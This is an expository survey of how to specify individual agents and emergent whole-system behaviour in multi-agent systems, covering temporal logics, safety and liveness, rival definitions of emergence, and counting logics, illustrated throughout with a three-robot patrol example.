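# Specifying individual agents and the emergent behaviour of the whole system

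## Agents, runs and specifications on two levels

A multi-agent system consists of several agents that act in a shared environment. An agent is a component that chooses its own actions from what it can observe. It does not have to be intelligent. In *Formal development of multi-agent systems using MAZE*, Li and Smith (2016) count the sensors of a self-organising network as agents because each sensor starts actions without outside control.

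A specification states precisely what a system has to do by separating its acceptable histories from its unacceptable ones. A local specification covers one agent, and a global specification covers the whole system. A group can fail its global specification even when every member meets its local one, and it can succeed even when one member breaks its local specification. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur et al., 2022) describes this problem in swarm robotics, where many simple robots work without central control. Engineers can specify a single robot in the conventional way, but the swarm's performance depends on emergent behaviour, which arises from the robots' interactions with each other and their surroundings.

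Suppose three robots guard a site, and each is always either patrolling or charging its battery. Each robot should do both again and again, and at least one should be patrolling at all times. Roboticists work on full-size versions of this task. *Multi-Robot Persistent Monitoring* (2023) deals with teams that must keep returning to certain locations while their members leave to recharge. *Time-Robust Control for STL Specifications* (2021) includes a plan in which one of two electric agents watches a target region while the other is at its charging station.

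### Runs and composition

A state is a snapshot of the system. Abadi and Lamport (1995), in *Conjoining Specifications*, define it as an assignment of values to variables. The patrol system has one variable for each of its three robots, with the value P if the robot patrols and C if it charges, so there are eight states, from PPP to CCC. A run is one complete history of the system, an infinite sequence of states s₀ s₁ s₂ …. The sequence is infinite because a patrol has no natural end. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, also represent programs that stop as infinite sequences, by repeating the final state for ever.

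A specification can be treated as the set of all runs that it allows. If M is the set of runs that a system can produce, the system satisfies a specification P when M ⊆ P, that is, when every run in M is also in P. If even one possible run falls outside P, the system does not satisfy P, however rarely that run would occur.

Composition is the operation that puts the agents and their environment together into one system. Each agent, taken alone, rules out some histories of the whole. A robot that strictly alternates between patrolling and charging rules out every run in which its own letter occurs twice in a row, and it leaves the letters of the other robots free. The environment rules out further histories. The composed system can produce whatever survives all these exclusions:

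M = E ∩ M₁ ∩ M₂ ∩ M₃

Here E is the set of runs that the environment permits, and Mᵢ is the set of runs that robot i permits. Intersecting two sets of runs corresponds to joining two logical formulas with "and", which is why Abadi and Lamport write that "Composition is conjunction".

The term E is easy to forget. Abadi and Lamport point out that no component behaves as intended in a sufficiently hostile environment, giving the example of a digital circuit with an input line at a voltage halfway between 0 and 1. The environment can also help. If the guarded site had only two charging points, the state CCC could not occur, whatever the robots did. The example has three charging points, so E excludes nothing and the robots themselves must avoid CCC.

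### "Always" and "eventually"

Ordinary language is poorly suited to specifying sets of runs. *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* (Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an instruction that a robot shall visit the kitchen and the office, which may or may not mean that the kitchen comes first. Temporal logic, a logic for statements about runs, removes this ambiguity with a few operators. G φ ("always φ") is true if φ holds now and in every later state. F φ ("eventually φ") is true if φ holds now or in some later state. Many authors write □ for G and ◇ for F.

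The operators require some care. An expert who wants the kitchen visited first might write F(kitchen ∧ F office), where ∧ means "and". Menghi and colleagues show that this is wrong because the formula also admits a robot that goes to the office, then the kitchen, then the office again. A correct version adds that the robot stays out of the office until it has been in the kitchen. To help engineers avoid such mistakes, they collected 245 mission requirements from robotics papers and derived 22 patterns from them, with ready-made formulas.

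Patrolling is one of these patterns, and its formula combines the two operators. GF φ means that at every moment of the run, φ holds then or at some later moment, so φ holds infinitely often. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026) gives "patrol" this form, with φ the statement that the robot is at a given location. The robot may keep leaving the location as long as it always returns. The reverse order, FG φ, requires that φ hold without interruption from some moment on, so the robot must eventually stay at the location.

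The two levels of the patrol example now fit on two lines, with ∨ for "or":

Local specification of robot i: Lᵢ = GF patrolᵢ ∧ GF chargeᵢ

Global specification: Φ = G(patrol₁ ∨ patrol₂ ∨ patrol₃)

GF sets no deadline. A robot that charges at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on satisfies GF charge, although a real battery would run out early on. *Multi-Robot Persistent Monitoring* therefore uses a latency constraint, which limits how long a location may go unvisited. Richer logics can express such bounds.

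### Safety and liveness

Lᵢ and Φ are different kinds of statement. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, observed that a correctness proof has to establish two essentially different types of property, which he named safety and liveness. A safety property states that something bad never happens, a liveness property that something good happens in the end. Alpern and Schneider later gave exact definitions:

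- P is a safety property if every run outside P has a finite beginning after which no continuation can bring the run back into P.
- P is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states has at least one continuation that yields a run in P.

The global specification Φ is a safety property, because later patrolling cannot undo an occurrence of the state CCC. Each Lᵢ is a liveness property, because however long robot i has spent at its charging point, it can still begin to alternate and satisfy Lᵢ. Someone monitoring the site can therefore detect a violation of Φ as soon as CCC occurs, but cannot prove from a finite log that a robot has violated Lᵢ.

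The two types also call for different proofs. To prove a safety property, one looks for an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. To prove a liveness property, one typically looks for a quantity that shrinks as the system runs and cannot shrink for ever. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so the two techniques together cover every property. The only property of both types is the trivial one that allows all runs.

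### Micro, meso and macro

Zambonelli and Omicini, whose scheme Li and Smith adopt, argued that engineers should work on three levels. At the macro level, they consider what the whole system achieves and ignore how its agents operate. At the meso level, between the system and the single agent, they choose interactions among agents that lead to this result. At the micro level, they design individual agents so that these interactions take place. A correct design keeps the three levels consistent.

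Li and Smith apply the scheme to a swarm of connected robots that must assemble themselves into a given shape, although each robot can communicate only with the neighbours it touches. The macro-level description specifies only that the robots end up in the shape. The meso level introduces a gradient. A "seed" robot, which holds a description of the shape, stores the number 0, its neighbours store 1, their neighbours store 2, and free robots move towards lower numbers until they reach a vacant place. At the micro level, a robot ignores any number higher than the one it already holds. Otherwise, it stores the number, adds one and passes the result on. The levels can conflict here too. If a robot that is the only link between its neighbours and the rest of the swarm sets off towards the shape, those neighbours lose contact and no longer receive messages. Li and Smith therefore add a rule that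 keeps such a robot in place.

*Macro-Programming Multi-Agent Systems* (Casadei, 2026) distinguishes scale from scope, which the word "level" tends to blur. Scale is how fine or coarse an observation is, and scope is how local or global it is. The specification Φ has global scope because it concerns all three robots. One can state it at a fine scale, as a condition on named robots, or at a coarse scale, as the condition that the number of patrolling robots never falls to zero.

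In the patrol example, the local specifications belong to the micro level and Φ belongs to the macro level. The meso level is empty because no specification covers how one robot should take account of the others.

### Three ways in which specifications differ

A heterogeneous specification is a set of different specifications that must all hold at once. They may differ by agent. In *Time-Robust Control for STL Specifications*, the first agent has a battery life of 20 time units and then needs 20 units at its station, while the second follows a looser charging schedule. Between them, the agents must visit the target region at least once within the first 20 steps and again within the next 20.

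Specifications may also differ by level. *Cooperative Task Planning of Multi-Agent Systems Under Timed Temporal Specifications* (2015) gives each of two robots its own deadline for recharging and gives the team the task of meeting at one of two places within 30 time units. In one run, the robots meet after 8 units and then recharge. This order is efficient if the deadlines are ignored, and it meets the team's deadline, but the faster robot recharges too late to meet its own.

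Finally, the specifications may be written in different languages. *Modular Multi-Agent Design*, by Fisher, Dennis and Hepple, lists logics of belief, goals, intentions, knowledge, ability and probability, all of which have been used to specify agents. One of its sample formulas means roughly that if an agent believes φ will come about and can bring it about in its next state, then φ will come about with a probability of 70 per cent. One cannot simply join this formula to Φ with "and", because a single run either satisfies Φ or does not, whereas a probability concerns the whole collection of possible runs.

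The patrol example is heterogeneous only in its levels. The robots share one local specification, and everything is written in the same logic, so the only difficulty comes from the gap between the levels.

### The patrol robots, run by run

Four runs cover the main cases. In each, the listed states repeat forever, and the letters stand for robots 1, 2 and 3 in that order.

| Repeating states | Local specifications | Global specification |
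|---|---|---|
| PPP, CCC | all three hold | fails at the second state |
| CPP, PCP, PPC | all three hold | holds |
| CPP, PCP | L₁ and L₂ hold, L₃ fails | holds |
| CCC | all three fail | fails |

The first run can occur without a malfunction, if three identical robots start together and follow the rule "patrol for one step, charge for one step". Each robot patrols and charges infinitely often, but the site is unguarded at every second step. If robot 1 starts with a charging step instead, the same three programs produce CPP, PCC, CPP, PCC and so on, and the site always has a guard. Whether the site is always guarded depends on how the robots' cycles line up, which no Lᵢ constrains.

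In the third run, robot 3 never charges. This violates its own specification but is enough to satisfy the global specification Φ, even if the other two robots charge forever. Robot 3 would look like the best of the three if we judged them only by the state of the site. Because the model has no variable for battery level, only GF charge₃ accounts for batteries running down. An engineer who dropped the local specifications because Φ seemed to hold without them would get a plan that no physical robot could carry out.

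The failure in the first run has a general cause, which follows from Alpern and Schneider's definitions. Together, L₁, L₂ and L₃ form a liveness property, because any finite beginning, followed by PPP and CCC in alternation for ever, satisfies all three. A liveness property can never guarantee a safety property, except for the trivial one. Any run that the safety property excludes has a finite beginning α that no continuation can repair. By the definition of liveness, α also has a continuation β such that αβ satisfies the liveness property, but αβ still violates the safety property. Adding more demands of the form "again and again" will therefore not protect the site, as long as the conjunction of all the demands is a liveness property. This has to be checked in each case, because Alpern and Schneider also show that two liveness properties can have an intersection that is not one.

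The robots lack a restriction on when they may charge. A timetable would work. If robot 1 may charge only at steps 1, 4, 7 and so on, robot 2 only at steps 2, 5, 8 and robot 3 only at steps 3, 6, 9, then at most one robot is ever away, and each can still charge infinitely often. A rule that a robot leaves its patrol only after another has promised to stay would also work. However, the timetable requires a common clock, and the promise requires communication.

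This raises two questions for any multi-agent system. The first is whether the given local specifications, together with the environment, bring about the global one, or in symbols, whether the implication (E ∧ L₁ ∧ … ∧ Lₙ) ⇒ Φ is valid. Fisher and colleagues set up a proof obligation of this form, with a separate term for the environment's contribution. Casadei calls predicting the whole from its parts the micro-to-macro problem, and notes that designers mostly tackle it by trial and error, with resource-intensive simulations of a limited range of environments.

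The second question is which local specifications would bring about a given Φ. This is Casadei's macro-to-micro problem. It is not enough for the local specifications to imply Φ, because contradictory specifications imply every Φ and no agent can satisfy them. Fisher and colleagues therefore require an agent's specification to be satisfiable, meaning that at least one possible behaviour fulfils it.

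## When a property of the whole counts as emergent

An emergent property is, roughly, a property that a system has and its parts lack. Attempts to define this exactly have produced several rival definitions, and Axelsson (2022), who reviewed part of the literature for systems engineers, found no precise definition that is generally accepted. The choice matters in practice because a behaviour can count as emergent under one definition but not another.

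Two runs from the patrol example serve as test cases. In both, each robot alternates strictly between patrolling and charging. In the synchronised run, PPP and CCC repeat, and the site is empty at every second step. In the staggered run, CPP and PCC repeat, and the site always has a guard. No robot's program refers to the site being empty or always guarded, so either property could be a candidate for emergence.

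### Surprise and novelty

Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère proposed a test that depends on the observer. The designer describes the system in one language and the observer in another, and a behaviour is emergent if the link between the two is unobvious enough to surprise the observer. Stepney, Polack and Turner, in *Engineering Emergence*, reject this as "too subjective". Their counterexample is the glider, a small pattern that travels across the grid in the Game of Life, where cells switch on and off depending on how many of their neighbours are on. By this test, a glider would be emergent only the first time someone saw it, and not even then if a friend had described it beforehand. The synchronised robots might likewise surprise an engineer at the first CCC but hardly at the tenth, although the robots have not changed.

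Stepney and colleagues ask for novelty instead, meaning structure that the rules of the system do not directly describe. To find it, they compare a low-level language L, which describes the components and their local interactions, with a high-level language H, which describes the resulting system. The emergent properties are the concepts of H that are distinct from those of L. In the Game of Life, "glider" is one such concept, because a glider moves across the grid even though the cells stay in place.

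The patrol robots are a weak example of emergence by this test. H needs the concept of a guarded site, but L can already express it as patrol₁ ∨ patrol₂ ∨ patrol₃, so the two languages differ only by an "or". Stepney and colleagues treat emergence as a matter of degree and suggest compressibility or relative entropy as measures of the distance between L and H, but they do not work out a measure. Polack and Stepney argue that classical refinement cannot bridge a large distance between the two.

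### Derivable only by simulation

*Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence* starts from a very broad notion, nominal emergence, which covers any property that a whole can have but its parts cannot. Being a circle qualifies, because the points of a circle have no shape. But it follows immediately from the points all lying at the same distance from a centre that the figure is a circle, and Bedau calls such easily derived properties "resultant". At the other extreme, a strongly emergent property has causal powers that cannot be reduced to those of the parts. Bedau sees no evidence that strong emergence plays any role in contemporary science.

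Bedau's own proposal, weak emergence, lies between the two. A nominally emergent property is weakly emergent if and only if it can be derived from all the micro facts, but only by simulation. The micro facts are the rules of the parts, their states, and any outside influences or chance events. Simulation means working through every local interaction, step by step. Bedau's example is the R pentomino, a starting pattern of five cells in the Game of Life. It keeps changing and emits gliders for 1,103 steps, then settles down. According to Bedau, the only way to find out that it stops growing was to let it run. If the rule instead turned every cell on at the next step regardless of its neighbours, the future of any pattern would be obvious without a simulation.

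Under this definition, a property is weakly emergent only if no short cut around the simulation exists. More computing power does not change this, because even an ideal calculator that might finish the simulation in an instant would still have to perform every step. If a short cut exists but nobody has found it, the property is not weakly emergent, even if everyone thinks it is.

There is a short cut for the patrol robots. With strict alternation, the site keeps a guard for ever if and only if the three robots do not all start in the same way. This rule covers both test runs, so neither exhibits weak emergence.

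A less regular timetable shows how this differs from surprise. Suppose robot 1 charges at every second step, robot 2 at every third and robot 3 at every fifth, and each patrols otherwise. The site has a guard for 29 steps and none at step 30. An engineer who had watched 20 faultless steps would be surprised, but could have predicted the failure from the Chinese remainder theorem, an old result about division with remainders. Because no two of the numbers 2, 3 and 5 share a factor greater than 1, all three robots charge together exactly once in every 30 steps, and shifting their starting times changes only when this happens.

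Weak emergence becomes more plausible when each robot's next move depends on what its neighbours have just done, as with cells in the Game of Life. Bedau describes a variant in which a cell is on only if exactly three of its neighbours were on before, and all starting patterns soon collapse into a few static or blinking remnants. Even then, one can predict the type of outcome with confidence, but must run a simulation to find out which remnants a given pattern will leave. Bedau does not count the general regularity as a derivation, because people learned it by watching many runs. Similarly, what engineers learn from a large batch of simulated tests may be a reliable guide, but it is not a proof from the robots' programs.

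### Scope instead of level

Ryan (2006), in *Emergence is coupled to scope, not level*, argues that the usual account of emergence is circular because it defines levels by their emergent properties and then uses levels to explain those properties. He replaces levels with scope and resolution. The scope of a description is the set of components and the period of time it covers. Its resolution is the smallest difference between configurations that it can capture. A macrostate has a broader scope than a microstate, a coarser resolution, or both. A property is emergent if it is present in the macrostate and absent from the microstate.

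Suppose first that two descriptions of the patrol team differ only in resolution. The fine one gives the state CPP, and the coarse one gives the number of robots on patrol, which is 2. The state determines this number, so any property in the coarse description was already present in the fine one, although coarser resolution can make it easier to see. Ryan calls such properties weakly emergent and regards them as a limitation of the observer.

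A change of scope is different, because a description of only some components may lack information that no calculation can restore. Ryan's clearest example is a secret-sharing scheme, which divides data into pieces so that any *k* of them reveal the data and any *k* − 1 reveal nothing about it. The data are present only at a scope of *k* pieces or more, which Ryan calls a novel emergent property. He holds that this property belongs at least partly to the system and does not depend on how much the observer knows.

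The patrol team has a property of this type in the staggered run, where at least one robot is patrolling at every moment. No robot can maintain this alone, and robots 2 and 3 cannot do so as a pair because they charge at the same time. Robots 1 and 2 can, as can robots 1 and 3. Continuous patrolling is therefore an emergent property of a pair of robots and does not require the third. Ryan calls the smallest group with the property a minimal macrostate and notes that there can be more than one if some components are interchangeable, as robots 2 and 3 are here.

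In the synchronised run, by contrast, the failure is not emergent. The site is empty at every second step, but a site with only one of these robots would be empty just as often, so the failure is already present at the scope of a single robot. The team lacks the emergent property that its designer wanted.

Scope can also extend beyond the agents. A key opens a door only if the lock matches, and Ryan considers it a mistake to attribute the opening to the key alone. Similarly, CCC cannot occur at a site with only two charging points, so an engineer there might credit the robots alone with reliability that came from the robots and the site together.

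Ryan and Bedau disagree most directly about systems for which running the system is the most efficient way to infer its outcome. Ryan puts these in his weak class because the outcome is already in the microstate and the observer has trouble extracting it. Bedau treats the need to simulate as a formal fact that holds for any observer. They could agree on every fact about the R pentomino and still differ about whether the difficulty of deriving a property makes it emergent. For an engineer, Bedau's definition concerns the work needed to predict a behaviour, while Ryan's concerns which components have to be present for it to occur.

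### Describing an emergent behaviour as an event

None of these definitions provides a notation for a particular emergent behaviour. Chen, Nagl and Clack, in *A formalism for multi-level emergent behaviours in designed component-based systems*, set out to supply one by describing behaviours as complex events. Chen (2013), in *A theoretical framework for conducting multi-level studies of complex social systems*, defines the terms. An agent has state transition rules, each of which changes a source state into a target state when a condition holds. The change that results when a rule fires once is a simple event. Several simple events related in a definite structure form a complex event. An event type specifies a class of events.

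Higher-level events can be composed of lower-level events, and can also group them together by ignoring differences between them. Chen's example of marriage combines both, since it takes two people in a particular relation, and it does not matter which two. In Ryan's terms, composition corresponds to scope and grouping to resolution.

For the patrol robots, one can define an event type "site abandoned" that covers all seven steps into CCC from another state. In three of them, one robot leaves its patrol while the other two are already charging. In another three, two robots leave together, and in the last, all three do. Only the last occurs in the synchronised run. This record is more useful than a counter that shows zero robots on patrol, because it also shows which robots left together. *A method for validating and discovering associations between multi-level emergent behaviours* (2008)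 uses event types in this way to study which behaviours at different levels are associated and how they depend on initial conditions. Chen concedes that listing the structure of a complex event is often impractical. In that case, one can define the type by a threshold on some overall quantity and examine the runs that cross it.

Chen also warns that the order in which a simulation updates its agents is effectively part of the model. The patrol example shows this if the robots take turns switching, robot 1 first, then robot 2, then robot 3, instead of switching simultaneously. From the starting state CPP, which was safe in the staggered run, they pass through PPP, PCP, PCC, CCC and CPC before returning to CPP. The site is empty at one step in six, although each robot still alternates whenever its turn comes. An engineer who tested only simultaneous switching from this state would have missed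 the failure.

Chen and colleagues use existing theories of emergence to decide which complex events count as emergent. Their main contribution is a language for defining a behaviour precisely enough to search for it.

### When every local specification holds and the global one fails

Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, relate emergence to what the designer wanted. They begin with a formula in which F is a specification that is either true or false of a behaviour, πᵢ is the behaviour of agent i, and π is the combined behaviour of all N agents. A property is emergent if

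F(π) ≠ F(π₁) ∧ … ∧ F(π_N)

The formula applies the same F to the whole and to each part, so F must be meaningful at both levels. "Somebody in the group is always patrolling" is meaningful for a single robot, because a group can have one member, but "the robots take turns" is not, because a single robot has nobody to take turns with. Most of the interesting global specifications either have the same problem or become trivial when applied to one agent.

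Their main definition avoids this difficulty by using separate specifications. The designer intends a global specification F*. Since agents act individually, the designer writes local specifications F₁ to F_N, whose conjunction is supposed to stand in for F*. Emergence consists of the cases in which all the local specifications hold and F* fails:

F₁ ∧ … ∧ F_N ∧ ¬F*

where ¬ means "not". In the patrol example, F* is Φ and Fᵢ is Lᵢ. Any such case is a counterexample to the claim that the local specifications bring about the global one.

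The two formulas classify the test runs in opposite ways. If F in the first formula is the condition that somebody in the group is always patrolling, the staggered run is emergent, as it was for Ryan, because the condition holds for the team but for no single robot. The synchronised run is not emergent, because the condition fails for the team and for every robot. Under the main definition, the synchronised run is emergent because L₁, L₂ and L₃ hold and Φ fails, and the staggered run is not, because all four hold. Altmann and colleagues are concerned with safety, so their main definition singles out unwanted behaviour and excludes a team that achieves more than its members were told to do.

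Altmann and colleagues trace the gap to two approximations. The first occurs when the designer splits F*. A designer can usually simulate what a set of individual actions will produce together, but not work backwards from a joint goal to the right individual actions, and agents often see only their immediate surroundings. The local specifications therefore capture F* incompletely. The second occurs when a programmer or a learning algorithm turns each Fᵢ into actual behaviour, which may satisfy Fᵢ only most of the time or under certain conditions. All software development involves the second approximation, but the first comes from having several agents and can cause failures even if F* is perfect.

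When something goes wrong, it helps to distinguish a fault in how the overall specification was split into local ones from an agent's failure to meet its own specification. If the site is empty because the robots all charge at the same time, as instructed, the fault lies in the split. If robots 1 and 2 are charging on schedule and robot 3 has learned to stay at its charging point for ever, robot 3 violates L₃, and rewriting the local specifications may not help.

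### Two gridworld experiments

Altmann and colleagues built two small tasks in which this gap appears. In each, two agents move up, down, left or right on a grid and have to reach all their targets in as few steps as possible. Each step loses 1 point and each target earns 50. One type of agent plans a short route through the targets. The other learns by trial and error, observing only its own position and that of its nearest target. Both types develop their behaviour without taking the other agent into account and meet it only in the evaluation, much as machines from different vendors might in a factory.

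In the coin task, the coins lie along a quarter circle, and one agent is equally far from the coins at the two ends. If it heads for the end nearer to its partner, the partner reaches that coin and each later one first, so the agent trails behind and collects nothing. In one example with five coins, the partner needed 20 steps to gather them all by itself. Altmann and colleagues generated 20 layouts with between 2 and 12 coins, and in 15 of them both types of agent showed the problem.

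Making the cost of a step depend on its position in the grid fixed the planning agents, because it broke the tie between the two coins. The learning agents instead received a changed observation, in which a coin appeared farther away if the other agent stood on the path to it. With these changes, the agents divided the coins between them and finished at least four steps sooner on average.

The other task has two rooms joined by a doorway, and each agent has to reach a target in the room where its partner starts. Both agents start equally far from the doorway, so they arrive at the same moment and block each other until the program stops them after 30 steps. Adding a target that sent one learning agent on a two-step detour reduced the mean time to 13 steps. The planning agents, again with altered step costs, took a mean of 16.8 steps. Choosing rewards so that self-interested agents serve the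 group is a separate research topic; here Altmann and colleagues adjusted the rewards by hand.

The doorway example also shows that the definition is ambiguous. Neither agent reaches its target, so in the shared run both fail at their own task as well as the joint one. The local specifications hold only if each agent is evaluated as if it were alone, with the door free. The patrol robot example doesn't need this assumption, because L₁, L₂ and L₃ hold in the same run in which Φ fails.

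The experiments show that the gap can arise in simple settings and that targeted changes can close it. They provide little evidence of how common the gap is elsewhere, because the grids are toy environments and the 20 layouts are variations on a single arrangement. Altmann and colleagues devised each repair after seeing what had gone wrong, and they acknowledge that the coin repair can fail if the agents' paths cross only just before a coin. Training was also unreliable, and in the two-room task it converged for only 6 of the 10 random seeds (the numbers that fix the chance events in a training run).

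### What an engineer can check

Surprise depends on the observer, so measuring the system cannot settle whether it will occur. Ryan says his weak emergence is also about the observer. The novelty that Stepney and colleagues require can be checked roughly by comparing two written descriptions, but the result depends on how someone chose to write them.

Bedau's definition does not refer to any observer, but in practice an engineer can usually show only that a property is not weakly emergent, by finding a short cut. Failing to find one does not prove that the property is weakly emergent, because someone else may succeed. The concept is still useful as a warning about the work involved, since the engineer has to simulate or search as long as no short cut is known.

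Once the components are fixed, one can properly test for Ryan's novel emergence by checking whether smaller groups of them also have the property. Three robots form only six groups smaller than the whole team, but the number of groups roughly doubles with each additional robot. The result also depends on what counts as a component, and Ryan admits that nobody can try every way of dividing up a system.

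The definition by Altmann and colleagues is the easiest to turn into a procedure. In a finite model, a computer can search for a run that satisfies every local specification but violates the global one, and for the patrol robots it finds PPP, CCC at once. A finite log from the real site can show that Φ was violated, but not whether each robot satisfies GF charge, so it may remain unclear whether the specifications or a robot was at fault. The engineer can check each robot's compliance up to the failure by replacing "again and again" with a deadline, such as a charge within every ten steps. All of this assumes that someone has written F* down correctly, which Altmann and colleagues acknowledge may not be true in practice.

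## Languages for one agent and for the whole system

An engineer can check a requirement only if the specification language can express it. The patrol example uses linear temporal logic (LTL), whose formulas describe single runs step by step. It falls short even for a single robot, because the formula GF charge₁ sets no deadline. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues, 2023) surveys alternatives, two of which fill gaps in the example.

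In signal temporal logic (STL), operators carry time intervals. The formula G F[0,10] charge₁ means that at every moment, the robot will be charging at some point within the next ten time units. Computation tree logic (CTL) can describe the runs open to a robot as well as the one it follows. The formula AG EF charge₁ means that whatever has happened so far, at least one continuation leads to the charger. A robot could satisfy this and never charge, as long as it could always still reach the charger. LTL cannot express this, because a single run does not show which other paths were available. CTL, in turn, cannot express FG charge₁, which means that the robot eventually stays at its charger for good.

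### Belief, knowledge and intention

Take the rule that robot 1 may charge if another robot is patrolling. In LTL, with X φ ("next φ") for the statement that φ holds in the next state, it reads

G(X charge₁ ⇒ patrol₂ ∨ patrol₃)

The rule allows robot 1 to charge in the next state only if robot 2 or robot 3 is patrolling now. But robot 1 may have no way of seeing where the others are. A version that it can follow uses its beliefs:

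G(X charge₁ ⇒ B₁(patrol₂ ∨ patrol₃))

B₁φ means that robot 1 believes φ. In the usual interpretation, the robot considers a certain set of states possible, and B₁φ is true if φ holds in all of them. The actual state need not be in the set, so a belief can be false.

Suppose robot 3 is charging. Robot 2 last reported that it was patrolling, but it has since left too. If robot 1 now goes to charge, it breaks the LTL rule but follows the belief rule. Sogokon and colleagues point out that treating an autonomous system like a human may require reasoning about its beliefs to judge whether its actions were justified. Robot 1 acted correctly on outdated information, so the messaging needs fixing. The belief rule protects the site only if something else keeps the robots' beliefs accurate.

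Knowledge is stricter than belief. K₁φ is true if φ holds in every state that robot 1 cannot tell apart from the actual one. The actual state is always among these, so a robot cannot know anything false. Suppose robot 1 can see robot 2's charging point but not robot 3's. In PPC, it knows that another robot is patrolling. In PCP, it does not know this, although robot 3 is on patrol, because PCC would look the same. If the rule used K₁ instead of B₁, it would needlessly keep robot 1 from charging in PCP until robot 1 had a sensor at the third charging point. An engineer can therefore use the knowledge operator to work out which observations a rule requires.

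Even perfect knowledge of the present does not protect the site. In PPP, every robot knows that the others are patrolling, so the rule lets all three leave at once, and the next state is CCC. Each robot needs to know what the others are about to do. Logics of belief, desire and intention add operators for this. A goal is something that an agent wants to bring about, and an intention is a goal to which it has committed itself. If I₂φ means that robot 2 intends φ, a better rule is

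G(X charge₁ ⇒ B₁I₂X patrol₂ ∨ B₁I₃X patrol₃)

Robot 1 now leaves only if it believes that a particular teammate intends to be patrolling in the next state. If all three robots follow such a rule, hold true beliefs and carry out their intentions, a team that starts with a guard never reaches CCC. An LTL formula could forbid CCC more briefly, but it would not give any robot a condition to act on.

These operators increase the computation needed for checking. A program that checks knowledge has to compare all states that look alike to an agent, and if agents remember what they saw, it has to compare whole histories. Fisher and colleagues report that nobody had yet developed procedures for automatically generating a program from a full agent specification with time, belief, probability and goals. A computer can execute some specifications directly, but the agent may then reach a state from which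 it can no longer satisfy the rest of its specification.

### Goal decomposition trees

These formulas don't specify how a robot achieves its goal, but a goal decomposition tree does. In *Agent Design with Goal Decomposition Trees*, Mermet, Simon and Zanuttini (2008) place the agent's main goal at the root and split it into simpler goals until each leaf needs only one action. Every goal has a satisfaction condition, a formula that is true once the agent has achieved the goal. Wherever a goal is split, an operator determines which subgoals the agent pursues and in what order.

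A tree for recharging robot 1 could look like this:

- Recharge (the battery is full): first subgoal, then second
  - Get cover (a colleague has agreed to stay)
  - Fill up (the battery is full): repeat
    - Charge for one step (the battery holds one unit more than before)

Mermet and colleagues define eight operators, each by a set of LTL rules. The sequential operator at the root has the rule G(success₁ ⇒ X start₂), so the second subgoal starts one step after the first succeeds. Repetition has the rule G(end₁ ⇒ X(¬full ⇒ start₁)), so the robot checks its battery after each charging step and charges again if the battery is not full.

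Each branching produces proof obligations, formulas whose truth guarantees that the subgoals together achieve the goal above them. For the repetition, the engineer must also name a quantity that shrinks each time, here the number of missing battery units. The obligations for different parts of the tree are independent, so an engineer who changes how the robot recharges need not prove again that it gets cover. The effort of proving them depends on the logic used for the conditions, because a theorem prover can do less on its own as the logic becomes more expressive.

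The method accounts for changes in the world between an agent's steps. Mermet and colleagues give the example of an agent that checks whether a candle is already burning before lighting it with a match. The wind may rise during the check and prevent the agent from striking the match. Similarly, robot 2 may leave its patrol while robot 1 is checking that it is there.

The patrol team's global specification can be added to the tree as an invariant of the environment, which every action must preserve. Leaving for the charger then needs the precondition that another robot is patrolling, and the engineer must prove that this holds at the moment of departure. An earlier check is not enough, because the other two robots may both leave between the check and the departure. The proof fails until the design includes something that keeps another robot on patrol, such as a binding promise.

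### Counting agents

For a large team, formulas that name each robot become impractical. Sahin, Nilsson and Ozay (2018), in *Multirobot Coordination with Counting Temporal Logics*, write [φ, m] for the statement that at least m robots satisfy φ. In their logic cLTL+, φ is an LTL formula about a single robot, and temporal operators outside the brackets describe how the count develops. The global specification becomes

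Φ = G[patrol, 1]

and stays the same for three robots or three hundred. Negation gives upper limits, so ¬[charge, 3] means that fewer than three robots are charging.

The position of the temporal operators matters. [GF charge, 3] means that each of the three robots charges again and again. GF[charge, 3] means that again and again all three charge at the same moment, which is exactly what Φ forbids. The local and global specifications of the patrol team fit on one line:

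G[patrol, 1] ∧ [GF patrol ∧ GF charge, 3]

For a team of known size, LTL can express the same requirements, but the formulas are much longer. Sahin and colleagues show how to translate [φ, m] by listing every group of m robots. There are 252 such groups for "at least 5 of 10" and about 10²⁹ for "at least 50 of 100".

Sahin and colleagues find a plan that satisfies a formula by translating the formula into an optimisation problem with whole-number unknowns. The number of unknowns and constraints grows in proportion to the number of robots. A restricted logic, cLTL, allows no temporal operators inside the brackets. If the formula is in cLTL and all robots move in the same way, the problem only has to include the number of robots in each state, so its size no longer depends on the total number of robots. Sahin and colleagues solved problems with hundreds of robots this way. For the patrol team,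 however, the restriction removes the local specifications. G[patrol, 1] belongs to cLTL but [GF charge, 3] does not, so a planner could leave one robot on patrol for ever.

Sahin and colleagues also look for plans that still work when some robots fall behind. A plan passes for a tolerance τ if it satisfies the formula whenever no two robots are more than τ steps apart in their progress. The timetable CPP, PCP, PPC passes for τ = 1 but fails for τ = 2, because robot 1 may still be at its first step when robot 2 is at its second and robot 3 at its third, and then all three are charging.

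*Compressing Correct-by-Design Synthesis for Stochastic Homogeneous Multi-Agent Systems with Counting LTL* (2026) uses a logic that can count agents to specify systems of identical agents whose actions have random outcomes. One of its formulas, F[p, N/2], means that at some point at least half of the N agents satisfy p simultaneously. The method covers only formulas whose truth can be confirmed from a finite run. This excludes Φ, because it cannot be confirmed from a finite log that the site will stay guarded.

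A formula that is the same for every team size still has to be checked for each size separately. *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms* notes that checking a swarm for every number of agents at once is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can do it in all cases.

### Zhu's scenarios

Hong Zhu's specification language SLABS describes a global situation by what groups of agents are doing. A scenario combines a pattern of behaviour with a statement about how many agents of a given type show it. For the patrol team,

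∀ r ∈ Robot: [patrol, charge]

means that every robot has just gone from patrolling to charging. ∃ in place of ∀ would mean that at least one robot has done so, and a further operator returns the exact number. This scenario separates a mass departure from a gradual one, although both end in the state CCC.

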